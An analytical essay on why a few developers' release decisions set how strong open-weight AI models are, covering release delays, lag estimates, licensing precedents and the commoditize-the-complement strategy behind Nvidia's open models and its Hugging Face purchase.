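# How developers' release decisions determine the strength of open-weight AI models

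## What open-weight release is and why a few firms decide how good open models are

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its *weights*, the numerical values the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, modify it, and keep using it regardless of what the developer does later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and charge for access.

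Few companies can afford to train a model near the state of the art, and even fewer release the weights. The quality of open models therefore depends on what a handful of companies can build and what they choose to release. Those companies are free to change their release decisions.

### Terms

Engineers also call the weights a model's *parameters*, and they count them to describe its size. Many of the largest open models are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks ("experts") and a routing step picks a few of them for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. Such a model has two sizes. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model occupies, and the active count, the number of parameters used to process any one token, determines most of the computation it needs. Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters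 in total and 55 billion active ones. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that each layer has 256 routed experts, eight of which run for each token, plus one expert that always runs.

Such a model is easy to download but hard to run. The smallest version of Ergo needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors, and the full-precision version needs 16. Many users therefore go through a *hosting provider*, a company that runs models, often other firms' open-weight models, and charges for their use. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, sells access to both Ergo and Anthropic's Claude.

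A *closed* model is available only through its developer's own service or through hosts that the developer has chosen. Customers usually reach it over an *API*, which here means paid access to a model on a provider's servers, without access to the weights. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it among eight closed models that appeared within ten days. Another of the eight was Qwen4-Max from Alibaba, which has published many open-weight models. A company can be a large publisher of open weights while keeping its *flagship*, the most capable model it generally offers, closed.

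*Open-source* AI is a stricter category than open-weight AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models do come with their training data and code, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes. With only the weights, outsiders can adapt a model but cannot reproduce its training process, so they depend on the developer for the next generation.

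A *licence* sets the legal terms of use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, published its GLM-5 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that permits almost any use. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, the model it published in October 2026. Lambert (2026) describes the terms in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Companies that deploy the model and take in more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta, which makes this a *revenue-gated licence*. Products must display "Built with Muse". The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether other developers may train on them.

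Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, trained it further on the outputs of its own reasoning model R1, and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

### The open frontier is a maximum

The *open frontier* is the capability of the best open-weight model available on a given date, and the *closed frontier* is the capability of the best closed model. Because the open frontier depends on the single best model rather than an average, one company can raise it in a day by releasing a stronger model's weights, or leave it unchanged for months by deciding not to.

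One or two releases can change how open models compare with their rivals. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The tie lasted about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Lambert estimates that two releases in October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam from the American startup Reflection, roughly halved the gap between the best American and the best Chinese open models. Without those two, he counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one.

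The refusals are harder to see, but it is possible to put a rough size on one. Meta launched the original Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. Epoch AI scored it at 155.1, and scored Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI published later that month, at 151.6. So Meta held a model about 3.5 points above the best open score in the same data. The index has lately risen by 14 points a year at the frontier, which makes 3.5 points worth about three months of progress. (The error ranges of the two scores overlap a good deal, so this is an order of magnitude and no more.)

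AI Central draws the opposite lesson from the same event. It argues that Meta's turn to closed models in April changed little, and that no single company's participation is essential, because six major labs publish competitive weights. This is true of the Llama models Meta had already published, which were by then more than ten points behind the Chinese leaders, so losing them would not have lowered the top score among open models. But Muse Spark, which Meta did not publish, scored above those leaders and would have raised it. The effect of a firm's withdrawal depends on where its next model would have ranked and how close the runner-up is, which can't be determined by counting labs.

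Only a few companies release open-weight models near the top of the field. In China they are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). In the West they are Meta, Reflection, the French company Mistral, the American startup Thinking Machines (Inkling) and, since December 2026, Amazon. Google and OpenAI have also released open-weight models (Gemma and gpt-oss) but keep their flagship models closed.

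### Capability lag and release delay

The distance from the open frontier to the closed frontier has two parts, and they have different causes.

- *Capability lag* is how long after the closed frontier a developer that is willing to publish weights builds a model of equal strength. Computing power, talent, data and distillation determine it.
- *Release delay* is the time between that developer's first offering the model and its publishing the weights. The developer simply decides this one. If it never publishes, the delay is infinite.

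If a firm is four months behind the best models and publishes its model's weights immediately, users of open models are also four months behind. If it sells the model through its API for six months first, those users are ten months behind, even though the firm's engineers are just as good.

Now add a competitor that is seven months behind and publishes at once. Users will take whichever model arrives first, so the lag at a given level of capability is

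$$L = \min_i \,(c_i + d_i),$$

where $c_i$ is developer $i$'s capability lag and $d_i$ its release delay. When the leading firm waits six months, the lag rises from four months to seven, because the competitor's model arrives before the leader's weights do. It also rises to seven if the leading firm never publishes again. The runner-up caps the damage that any one refusal can do. If every firm near the top changes its policy at about the same time, the cap disappears.

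The delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights already varies. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, eleven days later. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August to selected security partners only, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It held back the weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by 16 October, so the delay was about two months at most. The Indian Express noted that Muse Spark stayed proprietary for about six months, from April until its open version in October. Lambert thinks the published weights are probably a safety-tuned copy of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the delay for that version was shorter.

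### How far behind open models are

Other analysts tend to quote Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag. These are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number; GPT-5 scores 150. In October 2025, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson found that open models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Emberson estimated the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 ECI points.

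To get the newer figure of four months, they calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results. For each day, they took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between that date and the day being measured.

The four-month estimate depends on how "significantly" is defined. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Edwards and Emberson resampled them many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous to open models because it counts a near-tie as catching up. If they had required the open model's own best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer, since at 14 points a year,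 an 8-point gap takes about seven months to cover.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval, and the two estimates were calculated differently. The earlier one averaged over capability levels, while the later one averaged over days.

There are better reasons to suspect that the true gap is larger than either number. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train them on, and closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an independent analysis, compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use Chinese models through third-party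 hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host may serve a degraded copy.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the institute's running list of its work on the subject, showed no newer overall estimate by late November 2026. Other readings give a similar picture:

| Reading | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, from task-length data | September 2026 | about 4.4 months |
| Mozilla, from Epoch AI's index | 1 September 2026 | 5 ECI points |
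| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

At the current pace, five points again correspond to a little over four months. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, summarizing Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, gives a range of two to five months. The estimates vary partly because open models are closer to closed ones on some skills than on others, and partly because the lag can be defined in different ways. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures it from the date a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, although it scored 51 on the same index and the best closed model at the time scored 60.

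Most of the measured four-month lag appears to come from open developers trailing in capability, rather than from delays in releasing weights. Epoch AI's data lists Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which were among the strongest open models of early 2026, as open-weight releases with no earlier closed launch. If that is right, the leading open developers barely waited to release their weights, and any delay they adopt later would add to the four-month lag.

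### The ledger

A company that has finished a strong model can gain from publishing it in six ways.

1. *Adoption.* Developers try what they can download. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, also by Lambert, argues that Chinese labs first published weights out of practicality: they needed users, attention and feedback, above all from the San Francisco Bay Area. Usage figures bear this out for one kind of user. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests among many models, Chinese labs accounted for 73% of tokens in early December 2026 and American labs for 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. Consumers behave differently. American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter.
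2. *Sales of complements.* A complement is a product that customers buy together with another, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Free models raise demand for computing power. Amazon gives away Ergo's weights and sells the running of Ergo on its own chips. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint, doubts that lasting revenue is assured even there.
3. *Recruitment.* Researchers can point to a published model as their own work, and candidates can inspect it before they apply. This is plausible and very hard to measure.
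4. *Outside improvements.* People whom the developer does not pay adapt the model, find its faults and make it run faster.
5. *Pressure on rivals.* A strong free model limits what closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less profit to reinvest and makes investors value them lower. A company that earns its money elsewhere may welcome that.
6. *Political favour.* Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source in July 2026, in the same week as the launch of Kimi K3. A firm that publishes is then doing what its government has asked for.

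The other side has four entries.

1. *API income.* Once the weights are public under a permissive licence, any hosting provider can sell the same model without paying its developer. Competition then pulls the price towards the cost of computing. Revenue-gated licences are an attempt to recover part of the loss.
2. *Know-how given to competitors.* Rivals can study the architecture, distil from the model at will and measure themselves against it precisely. Amazon compared Ergo with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by how well each predicts unseen code, byte by byte. That calculation needs the probabilities inside a model, and whoever holds the weights can read them off.
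3. *Legal exposure.* A published model gives a copyright claimant something to search for memorised text, and the developer cannot quietly correct copies that others already hold.
4. *Misuse that nobody can recall.* A closed developer can block a user or withdraw a model. With open weights, users can strip out the safeguards, and no one controls access, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains in its account of tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

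How much a firm gains or loses by releasing a model depends partly on what other developers have already published. To win adoption, a firm needs the best *open* model, which may be much weaker than the best model it has. If a rival's free model is nearly as good as the firm's own, the firm may lose much of its API income whether or not it publishes, so publishing costs it less. One firm's decision to release or withhold a model can therefore encourage others to do the same.

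A firm can also compromise by publishing an older or smaller model, publishing after a delay, or using a licence that charges large users. Each of these options keeps some of the income but gives up some of the adoption. The current supply of open models reflects how a dozen or so companies weigh these trade-offs. Disagreement about how stable their choices are, and what would change them, is mostly about API income. Firms gave up little of that income when hardly anyone paid for these models, but they give up more as the number of paying customers grows.

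## The view that open releases end once models earn money

On this view, a company publishes its weights because it is behind, and it stops when it has caught up. Non_Interactive's *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay on a machine-learning blog, gives a plain version. Its author doubts that a Chinese lab whose models beat Claude or GPT would release the weights, and adds that Meta promoted openness when it was behind and halted it when it seemed to be ahead. The author likes open models and thinks the people who run open labs are sincere, but suspects they would stop if stopping paid. (The author signs as jbetker; jbetker (2022), in *I’ve Joined OpenAI*, announced a move from Google to a research job at OpenAI.)

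Lambert came to a similar conclusion in April 2026, in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. He expects more and more companies to release small, adaptable models, and fewer and fewer to release models near the frontier. Publishing the strongest model competes for money and attention with products that already earn revenue. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* says more bluntly that Chinese labs are closing their models because they need to make money.

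### The argument from catching up

Let $V$ be the yearly income a model would earn if its developer kept it closed, $s$ the share of that income the developer loses by publishing, and $A$ the yearly value of everything it gains by publishing. Publishing pays when

$$A > sV.$$

A company far behind its competitors loses almost nothing by giving its weights away, because few customers will pay for its model and $V$ is close to zero. $A$ is large, because an unknown company needs users, feedback and recruits. It also needs to convince investors that it trained the model itself and isn't reselling someone else's, and publishing the weights is a very good way to do that. Moonshot went through this stage. Its first Kimi model was closed, and according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, it was received so poorly that the company opened the later generations.

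As the company catches up, $V$ grows, probably faster than the model improves, because customers crowd towards the best models. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* observes that demand is for Anthropic and OpenAI specifically, and is much weaker for models that aren't as good. Sacra's *Moonshot AI* estimates that the company's annualized revenue rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $1 billion in August. If publishing cost Moonshot a third of what it could have earned, the yearly loss rose from $100 million to $500 million. The one-third figure is invented, and some customers surely came because Kimi was open. But for any fixed share, the loss grows in proportion to the income.

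$A$ does not grow like that, because a first strong release makes a company known and a fifth adds much less. The company has to convince investors only once that it can train a model. According to Non_Interactive, help from outsiders is also worth less now. Outsiders built software for running models cheaply and methods for adapting them, but most models are now so alike that the same tools work with all of them. A developer can therefore use the tools without publishing its next model.

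At some point $sV$ exceeds $A$, and the company starts to restrict its releases. It can do so gradually, by delaying the weights or keeping only its flagship closed. *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), from the software analyst firm RedMonk, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". It finds that delays before release seem to be getting longer, and that safety reviews used to explain most of them but commercial motives now explain more.

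Two assumptions in this argument are questionable. One is that $A$ consists mostly of attention. A company that sells chips gains from every extra model people run, however famous it already is, and Non_Interactive treats Nvidia as an exception for this reason. (Lambert is less sure even about Nvidia, whose open models could start to compete with its biggest customers.) Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, accepts that openness doesn't pay for training but argues that giving it up could hurt China more than keeping it, since open models spread Chinese technology and weaken American companies' advantage. However, much of that benefit goes to the country rather than to the company that pays for the training.

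The other assumption is that the company could have collected $V$. Chinese developers are short of chips, which makes it hard to serve users and train the next model at the same time (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. A developer loses little when a hosting provider serves customers the developer would have turned away. The shortage therefore keeps $s$ low while it lasts, which postpones the crossing but doesn't rule it out.

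### How close is too close?

People who hold this view disagree about the point at which developers stop releasing weights, and Kimi K3 was the first good test. In July 2026 it ranked third on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published the weights on the day it had promised. In the same month, Alibaba announced open weights for a new flagship model, although its closed releases had prompted ChinaTalk's headline in April.

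That counts against the view that developers would stop releasing weights as soon as a model came near the frontier. Lambert partly changed his mind, and in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* he describes a major shift in the most likely balance between open and closed models. The prediction in *Open Weight Durability* survives because K3 did not beat the best closed models, and partly because it is hard to test. If companies close their models only when they take the outright lead, open models could stay three months behind forever without disproving the prediction.

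Later events gave the view more support. Alibaba is aiming for $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026). In November, it kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed and promised only smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Moonshot attached a condition to K3 that its earlier models did not have. Hosting providers with more than $20 million in yearly revenue must make a separate deal with the company. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform exceeds it.

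### Investors, hosts and rivals

Companies also face pressure from investors. ChinaTalk puts Gulf investment in the Chinese startups MiniMax and Zhipu at about $100 million, against roughly $15 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI. A startup with so little funding cannot give away its main product for long unless someone else covers the cost. Investors want revenue they can value before a stock listing, and the company has to publish its losses regularly afterwards. Lambert expects strategy to change when investors begin to punish companies for giving away their advantage, and he expects the Chinese startups to face this pressure first.

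Hosting providers make it harder for developers to earn money from open models. Stratechery separates the fixed cost of developing a model from the cost of running it, which rises with sales. A host that uses free weights pays only the running cost. Suppose a developer spends 50 cents on computing to produce tokens that sell for a dollar, which leaves 50 cents to put towards training. If hosts with the same running costs compete the price down to 55 cents, the developer has only 5 cents left and must sell ten times as many tokens to recover the same training cost.

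This squeeze was still mild in 2026 because computing power was scarce and prices stayed well above running costs. It will get worse if the supply of computing power catches up with demand.

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in December 2025 that he saw a limited business model for open-weight models and thought someone must eventually charge, according to theCUBE Research's *Matt Garman’s AMA Reveals Insights Missing from his re:Invent 2025 Keynote*. A year later Amazon published Ergo. Amazon can charge for the computing, but his reasoning may still hold for companies that have only a model to sell.

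The last argument for this view is that open releases help rivals. Moonshot says K3's new architecture and training recipe make it scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, reaching roughly the same capability with 40% of the computation. One ingredient is a way for the model to relate distant parts of a text with less computation, and Interconnects identifies related designs in Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron. A competitor that adopts such an idea avoids the failed experiments that led to it. But academics developed much of this technique, and it spread through research papers as well as models, so a company that withheld its weights but kept publishing papers would still help its rivals.

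Sharing also cuts costs for the company that shares. *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) starts from the premise that research, rather than the final training run, consumes most of the computation behind a leading model. When all the leading Chinese labs publish, each saves on research. This gives each lab a good reason to want its rivals to publish, but a lab that stops publishing can still read their work. The savings alone therefore won't keep every lab publishing once one has something worth hiding.

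### What the database companies did

Something similar has happened with software. Several companies published the source code of databases and infrastructure tools. When other firms sold services built on that code, the companies changed their licences to stop them.

| Company | Change | New terms | Main alternative | Return by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 2018 | SSPL | DocumentDB, Amazon's compatible service | none |
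| Elastic | 2021 | SSPL or Elastic's own licence | OpenSearch, a fork led by Amazon | added the AGPL in 2024 |
| HashiCorp | 2023 | Business Source License | OpenTofu, a fork | none |
| Redis | 2024 | SSPL or Redis's own licence | Valkey, a fork | added the AGPL in 2025 |

MongoDB wrote the Server Side Public License (SSPL) for this purpose. It requires anyone who sells the software as a service to publish the code of the entire service, which no large cloud company wants to do. HashiCorp's licence bars competing products, but each version becomes open source after four years. A *fork* is a separate project that continues from the last open version.

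Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that Elastic and Redis both chose the AGPL when they returned to open source. This approved open-source licence makes a host publish its changes to the program but not the rest of its service. The returns were partial, because both companies kept their restrictive licences as alternatives. They were also late, since Elastic's founder said that Amazon was by then fully invested in its own fork, and Redis said that the cloud companies now maintained theirs. Both companies returned when they had little hosting income left to protect, as $A > sV$ would lead us to expect.

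Open-weight models face almost the same reselling problem, and Amazon is again a reseller. Forrester, a research firm, counted 18 open-weight models on Amazon's Bedrock service in late 2025, from developers including Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Moonshot's condition on K3 closely resembles the SSPL in that anyone may use the product but large hosts must reach an agreement with the developer. The precedent therefore suggests that companies restrict resale before they stop publishing. It doesn't show whether catching up with the leaders makes companies less open, because MongoDB and Redis already led their categories when they changed their licenses.

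Closing is also easier for a model developer than for a database company. Programmers can read a database's code and improve it, so a fork stays useful, and Amazon could continue Elasticsearch with a team of engineers. The blogger Voss compares weights to a finished loaf without the recipe, and nobody can continue Kimi without a new training run. The threat of a fork, which helped bring Elastic and Redis back to open source, is therefore much weaker for models.

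Old models also become outdated faster than old software. A three-year-old version of a database is usually fine, but a three-year-old model is nearly worthless to anyone who needs current capabilities. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that if Chinese labs stopped releasing models, products built on their existing ones would keep working but fall behind.

Legal uncertainty may also give developers a reason to stop releasing weights. RedMonk explains that courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, and that licences like the SSPL depend on copyright. If copyright doesn't cover weights, a developer that wants to prevent resale has few dependable options other than withholding the weights.

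### The next follower

The main objection to this view, which past cases support, is that one developer's exit encourages another to publish. Even if the view is right about the leading open developer and it stops releasing its weights, the runner-up then has the best open model. The attention that brings gives the runner-up a stronger reason to publish than it had before.

In November 2024 a report by Epoch AI put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had needed some 16 months to match the first GPT-4, as TIME reported. The gap was expected to shrink if Meta released Llama 4 openly, so the outlook turned on one company's choice. Meta did publish the smaller Llama 4 models, but never the largest, Behemoth. Open models stayed close anyway, an average of four months behind since January 2026 by Epoch AI's later measure, because DeepSeek, Moonshot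 and others took Meta's place. (Much of the apparent narrowing comes from the change of measure. The later index puts the same Llama 3.1 level with the best closed model of its day.)

To answer the objection, defenders of the view have to show that followers will eventually run out. Lambert argues that training a relevant model now costs billions of dollars rather than millions, which few companies can afford. But ChinaTalk concedes that distillation may keep second-rate models cheap, and that a company can create excitement more easily with an open model than with a closed one nobody wants to buy.

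Followers also depend on one another's models. Thinking Machines used Chinese models to get its reinforcement learning started, according to Stratechery. Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that distillation still requires a strong base model, which followers would lose if a leading developer stopped releasing weights. The remaining open developers may then fall further behind.

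Without some such effect, the argument that developers stop releasing models openly as they catch up implies that the gap between open and closed models will widen, not that open releases will end. If closing becomes worthwhile for any developer within five months of the closed frontier, a developer seven months behind will still publish its models, so open models will lag by at most seven months.

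The view is strongest if models more than five months behind the frontier can also earn money. RedMonk argues that the best open models are already good enough for many tasks, so their remaining gap with the frontier often doesn't matter. If customers will pay for "good enough", a developer a year behind also has income to protect, and so a reason to close its models. But those customers will pay only if nobody offers a comparable model for free. So open releases will end only if nearly every capable follower stops making them, including companies that make their money elsewhere.

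## The view that some firm will always gain by releasing

People who expect open releases to continue indefinitely argue that some company will always gain from them. Free models reduce the income of a company that sells only models, but they benefit one that sells chips or rents out computers, because its customers have more money left to spend on computing. If Moonshot or Meta stopped publishing models, chip makers and cloud companies would still want cheap models to exist, and so would any laboratory behind the leaders that had something else to sell. On this view, one of them would eventually find it worthwhile to pay for the next release.

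### Making the other product cheap

The idea is much older than open-weight models. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, used it to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. He began with the textbook fact that demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, fill more hotel rooms there, so a hotel owner would like flights to cost as little as possible. The lowest price that can last is the *commodity price*, which arises when many sellers compete to offer indistinguishable goods. Spolsky therefore concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

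Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to everyone else, including the companies that cloned IBM's machine. Competition among the clone makers lowered computer prices, so people bought more computers, and Microsoft sold an operating system with each one. Sun and HP, which sold computers, tried the reverse by funding the development of free desktop software.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, generalizes the idea in *Laws of Tech*. (He thinks Spolsky probably got it from Shapiro and Varian's 1999 book *Information Rules*.) A product such as a smartphone has many layers, including chips, an operating system and apps, and is useless if any is missing. A company can try to dominate one layer while encouraging so much competition in the others that their prices fall to cost. It then collects most of what users are willing to pay, without having to build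 every layer itself.

Companies that are behind can use the same tactic against a leader. Gwern quotes the programmer Eric Raymond on the computer maker DEC, which feared in the 1980s that Sun would set the graphics standard for workstations. DEC funded a free alternative, the X Window System, and allied with smaller vendors to make it the standard. That cancelled Sun's lead in graphics and moved the competition to hardware, where DEC was strong. A trailing AI laboratory could do the same to OpenAI or Anthropic if it had a strong business elsewhere, as Alibaba has in cloud computing and Meta in advertising. A startup that sells only its model may want the attention that a release brings, but it doesn't profit from models being cheap.

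### What a free model is worth to a chip seller

A small example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose every unit of AI use needs a model and a chip to run it on. The model's owner charges a fee $m$ per unit, the chip's owner charges $c$, and users buy

$$Q = 100 - (m + c)$$

units. Each owner is a monopolist, and neither has any running costs.

The model seller takes the chip fee as given and chooses $m$ to maximize $m(100 - m - c)$, which gives $m = (100 - c)/2$. The chip seller likewise chooses $c = (100 - m)/2$. Both conditions hold only when each charges 33.3. Users then pay 66.7 in total and buy 33.3 units, and each seller earns 1,111.

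If someone publishes an equally good model for free, the chip seller maximizes $c(100 - c)$ by charging 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. Its income rises by 1,389, so it would pay up to that much for the free model to exist.

Most of this gain comes from the model seller, who used to earn 1,111 and now earns nothing. The remaining 278 is new income. The two monopolists had each ignored how their high prices reduced the other's sales, so their total price was too high to maximize their combined income. Users also gain, because they now pay 50 instead of 66.7.

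A free model is usually somewhat worse than the best closed one. Suppose users value it at 10 less per unit. They will then pay at most 10 for the closed model, so its owner charges 10 instead of the 27.5 it would prefer. The chip seller faces demand of $90 - c$, charges 45 and earns 2,025. More generally, if the free model falls short by $g$, the chip seller earns $(100 - g)^2/4$, until $g$ reaches 33.3 and the free model no longer limits the closed model's price.

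| Shortfall of the free model | Closed model's fee | Chip seller earns | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 2,256 | 82% |
| 10 | 10 | 2,025 | 66% |
| 20 | 20 | 1,600 | 35% |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 0% |

A model that is 10 worse than the best therefore gives the chip seller about two thirds of the full gain. Closing that gap would add another 475. That might still be worth doing, but this last improvement is also the most expensive, because it requires matching the best laboratories in the world. A chip seller that compares the cost with the benefit will probably stop at a model that is good enough.

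In the example, the chip seller gains even if nobody uses the free model, because the closed seller cuts its fee to 10 to keep all of its customers. An open model's share of usage can therefore understate how much the model is worth to a company that sells computing.

The example also depends on the chip seller being a monopolist. If several companies sold interchangeable chips, competition would push $c$ towards zero, and a free model would mostly benefit users. Spolsky accuses Sun of forgetting this. Sun sponsored free software, which helped it sell computers, but it also promoted Java, a language that made its computers interchangeable with other companies' because Java programs run on any computer.

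Spolsky's second warning applies directly to chip makers. He thinks it is easy for software to commoditize hardware but very hard for hardware to commoditize software, because people dislike switching programs even when the alternative is free. In the example, the effort of switching acts like a larger shortfall. If a free model is 5 worse and adopting it takes effort that users value at another 15, the chip seller gets only 35% of the full gain. But many applications send text to a model and get text back, so switching models is often easier than switching office programs. The obstacle remains but is probably smaller than it was in 2002.

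### Nvidia's open models

Nvidia is the clearest case because it has the largest share of the AI chip market and has never depended on selling access to a model. In August 2026 it released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, part of its Nemotron family of open models. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia launches 30B open-weight AI model for agentic tasks*, the company published the training data and recipes along with the weights, which very few developers do.

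Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is for the routine work of AI agents, such as calling tools and checking results, while a larger model does the planning. It runs on a single data-centre processor or on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop machine. Someone who would otherwise pay for access to a closed model can buy an Nvidia computer instead. The company's announcement, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (Briski, 2026), presents the release as a response to customers who want control over where their AI runs.

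On the same day, Nvidia published a second tool that bears on Spolsky's warning. Switchyard is a free program that sends each request to whichever model suits it best, open or closed. Developers don't have to rewrite their applications to use it, which makes switching between models easier. Nvidia says that in its internal tests Switchyard matched the accuracy of the best models at nearly a third of the cost of using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 alone (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia launches lightweight OpenAI model for autonomous agents*). Despite the headline, OpenAI was not involved. If that result holds up outside Nvidia, a customer that used to send everything to Opus would pay Anthropic at most about a third as much for the same work.

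Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives public-spirited reasons for all this. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, argues that open models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training everything from scratch, and that they spread leadership in AI across many organizations. He doesn't discuss chip sales, but a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, explains that open models widen the demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Both motives can be sincere, and both support the same policy. The commercial motive is more useful for predicting what Nvidia will do in five years, since a new chief executive would inherit it.

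Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it planned to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. The article presents the plan as a response to Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware. The planned spending averages $5.2 billion a year, but such plans are easy to cut. In August 2026 Nvidia also announced a $6 billion deal with the coding startup Poolside to support open AI in the United States, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

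So far this spending has not put Nvidia near the open frontier, although the company has published more than 500 models. Nvidia compares Lightning with a Qwen model of similar size, not with the best open models. The worked example predicts roughly this behaviour from a company that wants cheap models to exist but doesn't need them to be the best. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia spends moderately because Chinese laboratories already supply strong models for free.

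### The purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Huang announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download open models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. That price is hard to justify by Hugging Face's own income, and makes more sense if Nvidia expects that easy access to open models will help it sell chips.

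Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face can also be interpreted less favorably. In Gwern's version of the strategy, a company encourages competition in other layers and secures a chokepoint in its own. Hugging Face would be a second chokepoint, because nearly every open model passes through it. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions are part of a longer investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden, and they may lead to nothing.

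Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, that it would keep supporting other companies' chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether companies keep such promises, notes that the last one is missing from Nvidia's regulatory filing and rests on Huang's word alone. That promise also costs Nvidia the most, because Nvidia is in Sun's position if open models run equally well on everyone's chips.

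None of this would directly make open models stronger, because Hugging Face mainly distributes models that others train. The purchase makes open models easier to find and run, but it doesn't add a new developer near the frontier. If Nvidia broke its promises, developers could still publish their weights elsewhere, though they would lose some convenience and audience.

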